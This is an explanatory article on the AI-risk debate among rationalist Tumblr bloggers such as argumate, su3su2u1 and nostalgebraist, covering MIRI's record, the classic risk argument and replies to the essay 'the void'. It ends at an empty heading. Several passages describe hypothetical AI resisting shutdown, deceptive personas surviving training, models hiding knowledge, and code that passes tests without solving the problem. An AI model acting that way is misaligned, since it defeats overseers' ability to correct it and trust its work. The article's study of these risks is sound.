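# argumate and scepticism about AI risk on rationalist Tumblr

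## Who is argumate, and how did rationalist Tumblr argue?

argumate is a pseudonymous blogger on Tumblr, a site where people publish short posts and repost each other's. They took part in the conversations of rationalist Tumblr, a loose circle of blogs, from the mid-2010s on, whose authors either belonged to the rationalist community or argued with it. That community grew up around two websites, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex. Its members share an interest in clear reasoning, in effective charity and in AI risk, the danger that AI more capable than people escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. Whether AI risk deserved serious attention was a question the circle kept coming back to, often with jokes and insults.

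This account draws on only two posts and one short reply from argumate's blog, which another Tumblr user copied into lukadjo's *October 2024* (2024), an archive of a month's reposts. None of them is about AI, rationalists or charity, so they aren't evidence that argumate held any view on AI risk or made any particular joke mocking rationalists. They also don't show when the blog began or whether it is still active.

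The longer post is about voting. argumate had just voted early in the state election in Victoria, Australia ("no credit, it's compulsory"), in a nearly empty polling place and without "waiting in a goddamn line". Victoria holds state elections every fourth November, which dates the post to 2022 at the latest. argumate wondered why people who vote early can't change their vote if something dramatic happens the next day. Because ballots are secret and carry no name, a second vote would be added to the first instead of replacing it. argumate proposed storing each vote under an opaque hash (a code that does not reveal the voter) and keeping the link between code and voter somewhere else, much as a postal vote travels in two envelopes. People could then change their votes whenever they liked, and election days would lose most of their purpose.

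The tone is flippant, but the proposal is serious, with a mechanism and an answer to the first objection. Its flaw is that it works only if somebody keeps a record linking each voter to their vote for as long as the voter may want to revise it, and whoever keeps that record can find out how people voted. With a postal vote, officials permanently separate the two envelopes before they count it.

### Rationalists, MIRI and effective altruists

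The EA Forum's *Rationality community* describes the rationalists as a social and intellectual community interested in cognitive bias, existential risk and Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as probabilities to revise as evidence comes in. It names Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander as the main influences. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, published the "Sequences", a long series of essays that served as the community's founding text. Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote Slate Star Codex.

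Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which argues that superhuman AI is likely to be catastrophic. In MIRI's *The Problem*, its researchers say they expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, and they do not rule out such AI within a year or two. MIRI was known for technical research in the mid-2010s, when rationalist Tumblr was arguing about it. By 2024 it had put policy and communications first, aiming to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

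Effective altruism is the movement to find and carry out the ways of doing good that achieve the most per dollar or hour. Its case rests on large differences in results. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. Many effective altruists consider work on AI risk worth funding alongside malaria nets, and critics on Tumblr and elsewhere aimed much of their criticism at this pairing.

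Some rationalists moved to Tumblr after LessWrong declined as a meeting place. *Effective Altruism* (2020), an outsider's account on Freethought Blogs, dates the "LessWrong Diaspora" to around 2013 and reports that some of the people who left went to Tumblr and took up social justice. A history on LessWrong attributes the decline mainly to Yudkowsky's departure and names Alexander as the most influential figure who remained. Slate Star Codex became the closest thing to a centre, though Alexander never had as much influence as Yudkowsky once had. The Alignment Forum's *List of Blogs*, last substantially updated in May 2017, suggests how varied the blogs were, with headings for left-wing politics, right-wing politics, fiction, religion and AI risk. It refers readers to a separate masterlist for Tumblr.

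Some of the blogs on that list are hostile. Alexander Kruel's is listed as "critiques of the LessWrong community". This fits how somebody on Tumblr described rationalist blogging, as a set of topics rather than a set of opinions. A reader, FeepingCreature, passed on that remark in the comments to Slate Star Codex's *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging* (2019). By that standard, a blogger who declares their hatred of Yudkowsky, calls effective altruism imperialism and dismisses the Singularity (the point at which machine intelligence runs away from human control) as "the rapture for nerds" is still doing rationalist blogging. Sceptics had the same readers as the believers, and often the same friends.

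Several other bloggers in argumate's circle on Tumblr wrote about AI. nostalgebraist, a fiction writer who also mentions having "opinions about AI and stuff, sometimes", later wrote at length about language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. su3su2u1, another pseudonymous blogger, criticised MIRI's research. Alexander engaged with the sceptics on his own Tumblr, slatestarscratchpad, where he wrote more casually than on Slate Star Codex.

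### The reblog chain

Tumblr users can reply to a post by reblogging it, which copies the post to their own blog with the reply at the bottom and shows both to their followers. A follower can then reblog the longer version and add another reply, forming a reblog chain. Replies in an ordinary comment section stay under what they answer, but reblog chains branch. Two people who reblog the same post start two chains, and readers of one may never see the other. A blogger who answers a criticism therefore can't be sure that the answer will reach the people who read the criticism.

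argumate's second post in lukadjo's archive began such a chain. It opened with the complaint that the world has a global economy and no way of coordinating it, which argumate thought was arguably just one case of a general inability to coordinate anything globally. A user called humanity-and-society asked whether other countries also had large numbers of religious people who "froth at the mouth" at the idea of world government, or whether this was an American peculiarity. argumate replied in a single sentence. Americans worry about a One World Government under the UN, the Pope or the Illuminati, while people elsewhere "already have One World Government and it's run by the US."

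The joke is aimed at American conspiracy theories, and it implies that the United States already has the kind of power over other countries that some of its own citizens dread. It is incomplete as an answer because it doesn't address the question about religion. It also fits poorly with argumate's opening complaint, since Washington could not run the world without some coordination. But it works very well as a reblog, because a stranger who has read nothing else in the chain can enjoy it and pass it on.

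Tumblr's format favours short, punchy replies. When someone reblogs a chain, their followers see all of it, so people have more reason to hesitate before spreading an eight-paragraph reply than a one-line reply. The newest reply also appears at the end of the chain, which gives a punchline more prominence than a careful qualification in the middle.

Long arguments still circulated. One, by an unnamed blogger whose post survives in Psyxe's *Babies Need More Than One Error Message*, was prompted by a conversation between argumate and another user, foolishmeowing, about the hard problem of consciousness, the puzzle of why any physical process comes with experience. The blogger argued that the problem is not specific to materialism. It resembles the question of why there is something rather than nothing, because both ask what makes a description more than words on a page. Any ingredient added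 to answer that question becomes another line of the description, and the same question applies to it. Theories that start from mind do not avoid this, since they take the existence of a mind as given. The blogger concluded that such problems have no answer. The post includes nothing argumate had said on the subject, but it shows that argumate's conversations drew serious replies as well as laughs.

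### "Against Interminable Arguments"

In March 2016 Alexander published an essay on Slate Star Codex, *Against Interminable Arguments*, about what this way of arguing did to people. He does not mention argumate in it. The same disputes had recurred so often on rationalist Tumblr that he had made a joke calendar of them to shame everyone involved, including himself. Some people who replied missed the joke and thought the group really should be ashamed, and on reflection he agreed.

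Alexander's model is the village in *Fiddler on the Roof*, which is peaceful until somebody mentions an old sale in which a horse may have been a mule. Then everybody shouts "HORSE!" or "MULE!" at each other. He thought rationalists were more prone to this than most people because of two norms he approved of. People should be able to defend their beliefs with evidence, and they should not feel confident until they have looked for counterarguments. A community that takes both norms seriously can come to see reopening an old argument as a virtue and refusing to do so as cowardice.

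Alexander distinguished productive arguments, which he joined because he wanted to, from interminable ones, which he joined because he felt he had to. He felt this compulsion partly because he wanted to correct bad arguments that everyone else seemed to believe, and insults made it stronger. He complained that nobody on Tumblr could just say that AI was not a big problem; they had to add that the people who worried about it were "cultish sci-fi dorks" who had never looked up what real scientists thought. He found such insults hard to ignore when they were also aimed at his friends, and harder still when people whose judgement he trusted seemed to be starting to agree with them. He also believed that some groups deliberately tried to make their opponents laughingstocks, so that anyone who didn't fight back had to either put up with contempt or hide their views.

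Alexander wrote that when he starts an argument this way, it goes badly. He becomes less willing to change his mind or admit a subtlety, because that would defeat the purpose of replying. He also becomes more hostile, to punish the other side's behaviour. The people he answers, and bystanders who agree with them, then feel the same pressure he felt. The quarrel stops when everyone has done enough to satisfy their pride, and it starts again with the next provocation. Alexander tied this to his earlier idea that an outrageous claim spreads because people condemn it, and that a claim that outrages only half the audience spreads further because the other half defends it. Reblogging suits this process unusually well, since a user who attacks a post in a reblog also distributes it.

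Alexander's obvious first remedy was to block people who provoke on purpose. He also wanted more patience between newcomers, who do not know that a point is old, and regulars, who have answered it many times. The burden can fall mostly on the regulars, and his main example was a trans person who has had the same debate about chromosomes two thousand times with people who find it new. His own equivalent was the well-meaning stranger who explains that a smart enough AI would see that paper clips are silly and choose compassion. He wanted to tell such people to search for the answer, but knew how annoying that is to hear. His most important point was that nobody has to defend their beliefs on someone else's schedule. He was moving his own arguments off social media to email, where there is no audience to perform for, and to books and long blog posts.

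His readers saw problems with this rule. One of them, Jiro, pointed out that it can turn into a demand that critics read a hundred-page document before anyone will answer them. Another, who had written a beginner's guide to high-frequency trading and seen informed people link to it for years, was harsher, suggesting that when a community says the answers exist but won't link to them, there may be nothing to read. It is fair to expect a community that doesn't want to repeat its answers to link to them.

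### Ridicule as criticism

The best argument for mockery in that comment thread is that it lets a critic reject a premise with little effort. The commenter Zorgon compared the critic of a closed intellectual community to an atheist faced with centuries of theology, an enormous literature that all depends on one assumption. Somebody who rejects the assumption has little reason to work through the rest. stillnotking made the same point with astrology, which nobody needs to study for thirty years before dismissing. birdboy2000 went further and held that some people are worth only "telling off as rudely as possible", though he meant fascists and most postmodernists.

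Mockery can also express a suspicion that is hard to put as an argument. In the 2019 thread on Slate Star Codex, a reader called brad objected to AI being presented alongside malaria nets. He listed what an outsider sees: people raising money to avert the end of the world, with unusual sexual practices and something like a doctrine of the elect. He said the combination set off "loud warning bells", but did not claim that the worry about AI was false. A joke about the rapture for nerds conveys the same suspicion. The list gives people some reason to be wary before they look into the matter, but much less once they have, because none of it bears on whether AI is dangerous.

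Some critics' main purpose was mockery. Members of r/SneerClub, a Reddit forum, told a puzzled newcomer in the *r/SneerClub archives* that they were there to follow and mock the "bad philosophy, science, and politics" of self-described rationalists. They had split off from a forum about bad philosophy because too many of its posts were about rationalists. In a second thread of the *r/SneerClub archives*, another member said the forum was attracting more and more former fans of Slate Star Codex. If so, not all of the sneering came from ignorance of the rationalists.

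The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who read both sides, wrote in *Not the critic who counts* that a Slate Star Codex post taught him something even when he rejected its thesis, whereas the sneers became predictable after the first few. Rationalist writing can become predictable too. In *Rat Traps*, Sheon Han describes a cycle of birth, promise, imitation and decline that especially affects genres that are easy to enter and rely partly on cleverness, and asks whether rationalist blogging needs to update. That description would fit jokes about rationalists just as well.

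Alexander complained that the jokes were out of date. In his Slate Star Codex post *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*, he compared critics of rationalism to people who accuse psychiatrists of electroshocking patients into submission. He wrote that modern electroconvulsive therapy is safe and effective, and that doctors seldom use it because everyone has heard that it is barbaric. He then parodied a typical critic of rationalists, who announces that nobody is perfectly rational as though rationalists had never thought of it. This is also ridicule, and it has the weakness he objected to, because mocking the laziest critics doesn't answer the better ones.

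Alexander's description of himself shows more clearly how ridicule affects its target. Insults made him concede less, so a mocking critic who was right was less likely to hear him admit it. In fearing that he would become a laughingstock, he assumed that mockery works on bystanders whether or not it is deserved. The joke calendar is the only case he reports in which a joke led him to change his mind, and he had made that joke himself, about his own side.

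## What were the objections to MIRI and the AI risk argument, and how were they answered?

### The classic argument

The case for AI risk that rationalists defended on Tumblr in the mid-2010s has five steps.

1. Machines can exceed human intelligence. Nothing known about the brain suggests that evolution reached a limit that engineers cannot pass.
2. They may improve themselves quickly. Designing AI takes intelligence, so a machine that is better at it than its designers could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. The usual name for this is an intelligence explosion.
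3. Their goals need not match ours. Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals, and a machine could be very good at reaching a goal that people find pointless or horrible.
4. Almost any goal gives a machine reason to gain resources and resist shutdown. A machine that wants to make paper clips can make more of them with more steel, and none if somebody switches it off.
5. So the first such system could be catastrophic. If it is far more capable than people and has the wrong goal, they may get no chance to correct the mistake.

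In his summary in Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI*, Alexander stresses the speed of the change and the crudeness of the goals programmers were then giving their systems. The scenario doesn't require a machine that hates anyone, and he wrote that it has almost nothing to do with Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films.

In this form, the argument shows only that a catastrophe is possible, because machines may improve quickly and their goals need not match ours. MIRI's researchers go further and expect one. In MIRI's *The Problem*, they also say they would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. To show that a catastrophe is likely, they need reasons to think that developers will fail to give AI acceptable goals and that nobody will notice the failure in time to fix it. Someone can accept all five steps of the argument and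 still reject those two claims.

argumate isn't among the people Alexander names in his account of the Tumblr dispute over MIRI, and the objections below are other people's.

The well-meaning stranger tells Alexander that a smart enough AI would see that paper clips are silly. This is an objection to the third step, that an AI's goals can differ from ours. It assumes that understanding what matters to people leads to caring about it, which doesn't follow. A chess player can understand that the opponent wants to win and feel no wish to help. But the third step doesn't establish how often an AI's goals would differ from ours. That depends on how people build the AI, and in the mid-2010s nobody knew how they would build a system that capable.

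Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI on its mathematics, doubted the second step. He thought it very unlikely that "rapid, discontinuous, and unanticipated developments" would take AI to superhuman levels. If he was right, people would see weaker systems fail before they had to deal with stronger ones, and would have a better idea of what to expect from the first very capable system. Gradual progress would give people more time and more failures to learn from, but this would help only if they used them, and it wouldn't by itself give AI the right goals.

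A more general objection is that nobody could know enough to estimate the danger. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a member's farewell post, contrasts the community's habits with those of successful physicists and engineers, who ask how uncertain a calculated probability is before they ask what it is. If the uncertainty is too great, they draw no conclusion, and they reduce it by building and testing models. This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure for the lives that a donation to MIRI would save, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger, because somebody who can't estimate a risk can't conclude that it is small either.

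### "Tumblr on MIRI"

The best-documented Tumblr dispute was about MIRI, not the AI risk argument. Alexander wrote it up in October 2014 and asked commenters not to debate how likely the scenario was, because the post was about "MIRI as an organization". He disclosed that he had done odd jobs for MIRI some years earlier.

The dispute began with a complaint by su3su2u1, who had a PhD in physics and worked in machine learning. su3su2u1 said that almost every effective altruist they knew gave money to MIRI, which, judging by its past decade, was "primarily a fanfic and blog-post producing organization". To su3su2u1, donating to it looked like spending money on personal entertainment. The fanfic was Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter story. Alexander called the complaint partly a mean-spirited potshot, because what employees write in their own time is nobody's business. He did think, though, that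 MIRI had once given Yudkowsky a couple of weeks to work on the story as outreach. su3su2u1 later explained the serious premise behind the joke, which was that donors should judge MIRI by its research because it called itself a research institute, and that it had done very little research.

Alexander answered by listing MIRI's achievements. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Stuart Russell had given its cause attention or support. *Superintelligence*, a bestseller by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, drew partly on MIRI's ideas. MIRI had held seven research workshops, one of which had produced a proposed way around a classic theorem that a formal language cannot define its own truth. Former employees and sympathisers worked across the technology industry, including Shane Legg, whose early work MIRI had helped to fund and who had pushed Google to set up an AI ethics board.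 Alexander admitted that crediting MIRI with all this took some faith, since the same people might have done the same things without it.

su3su2u1 replied with a count. MIRI's website listed six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in the organisation's whole existence, and most students finishing a physics PhD publish as many on their own in about half the time. Hardly anyone cited the papers except MIRI itself and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. su3su2u1's own most-cited physics paper, from a field they had since left, had more citations than everything MIRI had published in peer-reviewed journals put together. Famous supporters proved little, because BlackLight Power, whose founder believed he could get energy by burning water, had raised nearly $100 million with the help of big names in the energy business.

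The comparison with physics is somewhat unfair, because physicists generally publish more than mathematicians, often in large teams, and have far more colleagues to cite them. But Alexander didn't dispute the count, and different publishing habits can't fully explain such a large gap.

He argued instead that su3su2u1 was judging MIRI by the wrong standard, because until about 2013 it had largely been an organisation for raising awareness, and it had done that extremely well. He compared its work to Al Gore's film about global warming, which he said nobody would dismiss as mere fundraising, because its purpose was to make the public worry. As evidence he quoted the 2008 website of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, where the institute described its work as "research, education, and outreach". The quotation supports su3su2u1's position at least as well, since it lists research first.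 su3su2u1 also remembered talks from well before 2013 in which the institute called research on safe AI its primary purpose and claimed to be uniquely placed to do it.

Alexander had a stronger answer about the staff. su3su2u1 had described the active researchers as a few graduate students from outside mathematics and computer science. Alexander counted fourteen people with "research" in their titles, some of whom worked on social and historical questions. The others included three people with PhDs in mathematics or computer science and two who were studying for PhDs in mathematics. He thought this was a good team for a budget of about $1 million a year, given that Google had recently paid $400 million for Legg and his colleagues. He also pointed out that the standard AI textbook, by Russell and Google's Peter Norvig, had three pages on the idea that success in AI might end the human race,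 and cited Yudkowsky. This did not persuade su3su2u1, who replied that they had attended conferences with Nobel laureates but did not claim to have worked with them. They added that if Russell wanted to help, he could publish a good technical result with Yudkowsky.

The remaining objection was MIRI's lack of citations, and Alexander was pleased that the quarrel had narrowed to something close to a question of fact. He and two allies, Tarn and MIRI employee Robby, suggested several explanations. Much of MIRI's work had been on strategy, such as when to expect advanced AI, and no academic field existed to cite it. Its mathematics was also new, and few people were working on the same problems. Robby added that MIRI was short of staff, that Yudkowsky was slow at formal writing, and that it wanted to hire somebody to turn results into papers. A blogger called Alyssa took a harder line. As Alexander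 understood her, she argued that academics pursue papers and citations at the expense of progress, and that MIRI had enough outside support not to do the same.

Alexander had some sympathy with Alyssa, because he had spent weeks on paperwork for a psychiatric study that would otherwise have taken him two hours. The mathematically trained readers who commented on Slate Star Codex were less sympathetic. Ilya Shpitser called it silly to measure output by the number of papers, but said that a mathematical result left as a blog post or white paper is still "half-baked", because writing it up properly often exposes serious problems. Jadagul, a research mathematician, agreed that a surprising number of proofs fail between the sketch and the finished document. If so, the formal write-up that MIRI was putting off was part of the research.

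Alexander gave su3su2u1 the last word. MIRI said it wanted AI researchers to take up its ideas, and su3su2u1 valued citations as a direct record of which researchers had done so, not for their prestige. Celebrity endorsements were at best a means to that end, so su3su2u1 saw no reason to count them when citations measured the uptake itself. They also quoted Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, who had found MIRI's output per person low and its staff too busy with other things. One commenter, Gavin, suspected that GiveWell couldn't risk endorsing such a strange cause, whatever it thought of it. Alexander replied that GiveWell would then have kept quiet, but it had chosen to criticise.

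su3su2u1 had the stronger argument about MIRI's research up to 2014. Even Alexander's summary said that both sides seemed to agree MIRI had done badly at getting published and cited, though they disagreed about whether that was forgivable in a small organisation that had only just turned to mathematics. Alexander wondered whether inexperienced amateurs might deserve more money, not less, if they were the only people attempting something necessary. His next paragraph weakens that suggestion, because donors worried about AI risk could give to Bostrom's institute, which he said had "oodles of papers and citations and prestige".

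That advice also shows why an attack on MIRI doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. If MIRI had wasted every dollar it received, the five steps would be no stronger or weaker, and a person who believed them would have reason to fund somebody else. Proof that AI is dangerous would not have shown that MIRI was spending its money well, either. Christiano took the danger seriously, but he did not think MIRI was much better prepared for the technical problems than future mainstream AI researchers would be. When critics treated the two questions as one, MIRI's defenders could easily answer a complaint about its papers by arguing that AI might end the world.

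su3su2u1's test was whether AI researchers were paying attention, and in 2014 few were. In 2023 many senior researchers endorsed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, which MIRI quotes in *The Problem*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The idea had therefore reached the people su3su2u1 said it had to reach, although signing a statement takes less effort than using somebody's theorem, and nobody can say how many of the signatories became concerned because of MIRI.

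### Strange conclusions and strange believers

Other sceptics thought they could reject the argument without checking its steps. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a talk that made this case alongside more technical objections. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) describes him as sceptical of the standard assumptions and doubly sceptical of the extreme-sounding claims, attitudes and policies that seem to follow from them. The reply deals separately with the talk's broader implications, whether the core idea is right (the "inside view"), and how people conduct such discussions. Taking the inside view means judging a claim by the reasons offered for it, while taking the outside view means judging it by how similar claims, and the people who make them, have usually turned out.

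The outside view is a sensible way to treat most predictions of doom. Many groups have announced the end of the world, and anyone who dismissed them all unheard would have been right each time. This is the serious version of "the rapture for nerds", and of the list of warning signs that brad gave on Slate Star Codex. The argument has two weaknesses. First, people can look back only if every prediction of human extinction has failed, so the record would look the same however dangerous the world had been. Second, the result depends on the comparison. AI risk looks absurd when grouped with the predictions of doomsday sects, but like an ordinary worry about a powerful technology when grouped with warnings about nuclear weapons. To choose between these comparisons, the sceptic has to ask whether the believers have good reasons, which means returning to the five steps.

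The complaint that AI risk sounds like science fiction has the same problem. When the left-wing writer Nathan Robinson made it, *Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument Against AI Risk* replied that warming of more than five degrees sounds like science fiction too, and that there has never been a nuclear war. The reply shows that a claim can sound like fiction and still be worth worrying about, but its examples are better supported than AI risk was when Tumblr was arguing about it. Scientists had measured the warming, and atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. In the mid-2010s nobody could point to a machine that had resisted being switched off, so a sceptic who meant that the case was all theory had a point, and the comparison doesn't answer it. Experiments on language models have since changed the evidence each side can cite.

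Most people can't check an argument about self-improving machines for themselves, so they have to decide whom to trust, and believers' habits matter more to that decision. Another commenter on Slate Star Codex, Edward Scizorhands, agreed with brad and said that trying to save the world from AI is "using up all your weirdness points at once". He was describing how supporters lose credibility by taking up the cause. This happens even if they are right, and it mattered more to MIRI once its main business was persuading the public.

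### What MIRI became

su3su2u1 had refused to credit MIRI with a change of direction that it might not carry through. It did carry it through. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the move from outreach to mathematics to 2013, under Luke Muehlhauser, and says that Nate Soares continued it after taking over in 2015. In January 2021 MIRI's home page still described its work as "foundational mathematical research". The papers it featured included *Logical Induction*, on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, on how a system trained for one goal might end up pursuing another.

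MIRI then gave up on research as its main hope. Yudkowsky and Soares came to think that their own efforts to make AI safe had failed, and by 2024 the organisation had gone back to outreach, which it had cut in 2013, but with a new audience. MIRI argued in its 2024 communications strategy that people would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that AI threatened their lives and their children's. It wanted to "shatter" the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people consider respectable, rather than shift it. Since no such laws were close, MIRI also made a smaller request, that governments and AI companies install an "off-switch" so that they could shut everything down if they later decided to.

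In November 2025 MIRI's governance team followed this with a proposal for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. Argumate had complained in another context that the world has no good way of coordinating anything, and any such treaty would face that problem. Malo Bourgon of MIRI said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that anyone who could build a superintelligence and keep control of it would become enormously powerful, though he doubted that talk of controlling one even makes sense. A government that expected to stay in control would be strongly tempted to cheat. To remove that temptation, MIRI has to convince governments that nobody could control a superintelligence, which is harder to get across than the idea that AI is dangerous.

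Some sympathisers also questioned the plan. A reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update asked why MIRI put cooperation to halt AI ahead of making people cleverer, for example by copying human minds into computers. The question is fair even if mind uploading seems far-fetched, because a halt would only delay AI, and MIRI has to say what people should do with the extra time.

The dispute about MIRI's output resumed with its 2025 fundraiser. On the fundraiser's page, a writer defending MIRI said that donations used to lead to research publications and had more recently led to the governance team's work and a book, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The writer also warned against funding only projects with a short and obvious path to results, and repeated a colleague's joke that wages are for people who can demonstrate the value of their labour within an hour. su3su2u1 would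 probably not have accepted this defence from a research institute. Citations are a poor test of a campaign for a treaty, but su3su2u1's underlying demand was that MIRI show it is reaching the people its plan depends on, and that applies as much to legislators as it did to AI researchers.

MIRI's change of strategy supports part of su3su2u1's case. MIRI's leaders acknowledge that people who gave money in 2014 so that MIRI could work out how to make AI safe did not get what they paid for. su3su2u1 blamed this failure on an unproductive organisation, while MIRI's leaders concluded that the problem was too hard to solve in the time available, which made them more worried about AI than before.

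A critic who commented on MIRI's communications strategy on LessWrong argued that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI, "brain in a box in a basement" style. The critic added that he had mocked neural networks, the approach behind today's AI, and repeatedly played down the importance of computing power. These are serious mistakes for somebody who asks the public to trust his forecasts. They weaken Yudkowsky's version of the second step, but they don't weaken the claims about goals and shutdown, which apply equally to neural networks.

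## How do language models change the Tumblr debate about AI?

In the mid-2010s, both sides on Tumblr argued about machines that nobody had built. Companies have since built language models, so people can check some of the old claims against what the models do. The two posts and one reply by argumate don't discuss language models or AI hype, so we can't tell from them whether argumate's view changed after OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019.

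A sceptic may doubt that language models can do much, that the companies selling them describe them honestly, or that AI will ever cause a catastrophe. Any one of these doubts can be held without the others. Someone can think AI companies exaggerate and still expect a catastrophe, or be impressed by the models and still think a catastrophe is a fantasy.

### "the void"

The most developed criticism from argumate's circle is nostalgebraist's *the void* (2025), a roughly 17,000-word essay first posted on Tumblr. In it, nostalgebraist accepts that the models are capable and sometimes behave badly, but partly blames the people who worry about AI for that behaviour. nostalgebraist had practical experience with language models from running a Tumblr bot that used them to imitate their own blog. The first versions, built on GPT-2, picked up nostalgebraist's style and favourite topics but made little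 sense. The last version used a much better model and was far more coherent.

The essay begins by explaining how companies make an assistant such as ChatGPT. They first train a "base model" to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. To do this well, the model has to pick up clues about who is writing and what they are trying to say. Nearly all of that text had a real author, so the clues were about a real person. Then in 2021 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposed having a base model play an AI assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. No such assistant existed, so anyone who wrote sample conversations for it was in effect writing science fiction.

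This left the character mostly blank. Its creators had decided that it should be helpful, but not what it cared about or why it wanted to help. nostalgebraist wrote that there is "a void at its core", which the model has to fill with whatever it can find. Later models could fill it from the web, which by then was full of descriptions of ChatGPT and its rivals and warnings that AI would turn on people. Safety researchers add to this material when they publish scenarios about treacherous AI, or reports of experiments in which they deceived a model to see whether it would misbehave. A model that learns from such text what AI assistants are like may start to behave that way.

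nostalgebraist also mocked rationalists for treating Claude's good behaviour as irrelevant: "The bad ones will come later (later, always later…)". But the essay doesn't conclude that AI is safe, and nostalgebraist did not want people to stop discussing the danger. In a reply to a reader, they suggested that developers work out what kind of character they would want to live alongside, describe it in full, and be honest with it about what it is. They also wanted writers to imagine good AI in as much detail as they imagine dangerous AI.

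### What alignment researchers replied

Several people who work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend, answered in the comments on LessWrong. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with nearly everything except the idea that writing about misaligned AI has much effect. He imagined a model that could end up with either a good persona or a bad one, and said more discussion of misalignment might raise the odds of the bad one by "a couple bits". Each bit doubles the odds, so if they were 1 to 100, two bits would raise them to 4 to 100. He argued that post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, moves the odds by many orders of magnitude more, so whichever persona it favours should win.

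That calculation assumes that the two personas would behave differently during post-training. Another commenter pointed out that many characters, including a deceitful one, could behave well throughout training. If so, post-training would not select between them, but the pretraining text might. Vivek Hebbar doubted that training follows the arithmetic of odds, and thought Hubinger's point reduced the worry by half at most. Jan Kulveit suggested that heavy pressure on a model might produce a persona used to living under surveillance and "really fluent in doublethink".

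janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, thought that any method which works only if models never read about misalignment will fail eventually. The real danger was a feedback loop. janus's example was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly in public. If developers penalise later models for mentioning Sydney, the models still know about it, but they learn to hide what they know. janus would rather teach a model to acknowledge Sydney and explain why it has chosen to be different.

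Sam Marks doubted that developers could talk a model into being good. Developers will sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake, for instance when a model writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and learning to cheat gives the model evidence that it is not a good character. Users can also tell a model, truly or falsely, that people are its enemies. Marks questioned nostalgebraist's sympathy for Claude in some of the experiments, where it had acted as a decent person might. He wasn't confident, but he thought that as long as nobody can reliably align AI, it may matter more for a model to be open about what it is doing than to follow its conscience.

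David Krueger had the sharpest criticism of nostalgebraist's essay. The essay mocks "inner alignment", the worry that training can leave a system with goals its developers did not choose, as a revival of an "odd fad" among rationalists in 2016. But a character that developers left vague, and that acquires bad traits as a result, looks like an example of that problem. nostalgebraist had found a new way for it to arise, and the two sides agree more than the mockery suggests.

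Richard Ngo replied that people also start with vague identities and fill them in, and Grace Kind's *Humans Are Voids Too* (2025) develops the same thought with examples such as improvised acting. Another commenter pointed out that the comparison is limited because people get hungry, tired and lonely whatever character they adopt, and these needs restrict which characters they can keep up. Chris Leong thought the void was already shrinking, because companies now write detailed specifications of how their models should behave. nostalgebraist seems unconvinced. In a 2026 post listed in gwern.net's *'AI mode collapse' directory*, they argue from "subjective observations" that assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent.

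Hubinger and nostalgebraist disagree about the size of an effect, which an experiment could measure. One commenter proposed training a series of base models, each on text from before a different year, then turning each into an assistant and comparing how they behave. Another warned that the models limited to earlier text might have too little to learn from. The essay's account of the assistant has become fairly standard. A later introduction, *llms roleplay characters*, recommends the essay alongside Anthropic's own paper on the "persona selection model".

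### What early MIRI expected

MIRI's old examples support the LessWrong critic who said that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving program. In one, a machine told to fill a cauldron has a reason to stop people from pressing its suspend button. In examples like this, programmers write down the goal, and the trouble comes from what they forgot to include. Machine-learning researchers used to dismiss the paper-clip story because nobody would program goals into a general AI so directly. They were right about the method, since developers of language models shape behaviour through training, which takes large companies with enormous computing power.

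Some of MIRI's texts, however, such as *Risks from Learned Optimization*, whose lead author was Hubinger, deal with trained systems rather than handwritten programs. In 2018 Yudkowsky was already discussing AI that imitates people. He was most interested in one suggestion in a proposal of Christiano's, that exact imitation might "bypass the usual dooms of reinforcement learning", the method of training a system by rewarding it for results. Language models begin as imitators, which is good news on this view, but their imitation is not exact, and developers now follow it with a great deal of reinforcement learning. In *The Problem*, MIRI bases its expectation of smarter-than-human AI on "recent machine learning progress".

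A defender of MIRI's forecasts compared them with those of climate scientists, who can make predictions about 2100 without being able to predict the weather two months ahead. The critic who commented on MIRI's communications strategy was unconvinced, and added that Yudkowsky had caricatured the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose predictions of when advanced AI would arrive were better than Yudkowsky's. The comparison also gives MIRI too much credit, since climate scientists can test their models against past temperatures.

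Readers of "the void" argued about what would count as such a test. One complained that sceptics keep citing the mild behaviour of current models, although the original arguments never predicted that AI too weak to take over the world would try. A second replied that current models make mistakes all the time, so if almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seize power, some should have wrongly concluded that they could succeed and tried. The first commenter answered that current models pursue goals less strongly than people do, and that part of the theory would fail if an AI clearly able to take over didn't, even though nobody had done a lot of work to prevent it. That is a real test, but nobody could safely run it. Sceptics can fairly complain that if no earlier evidence can count against a theory, earlier evidence shouldn't count in its favour either.

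### What the models can do

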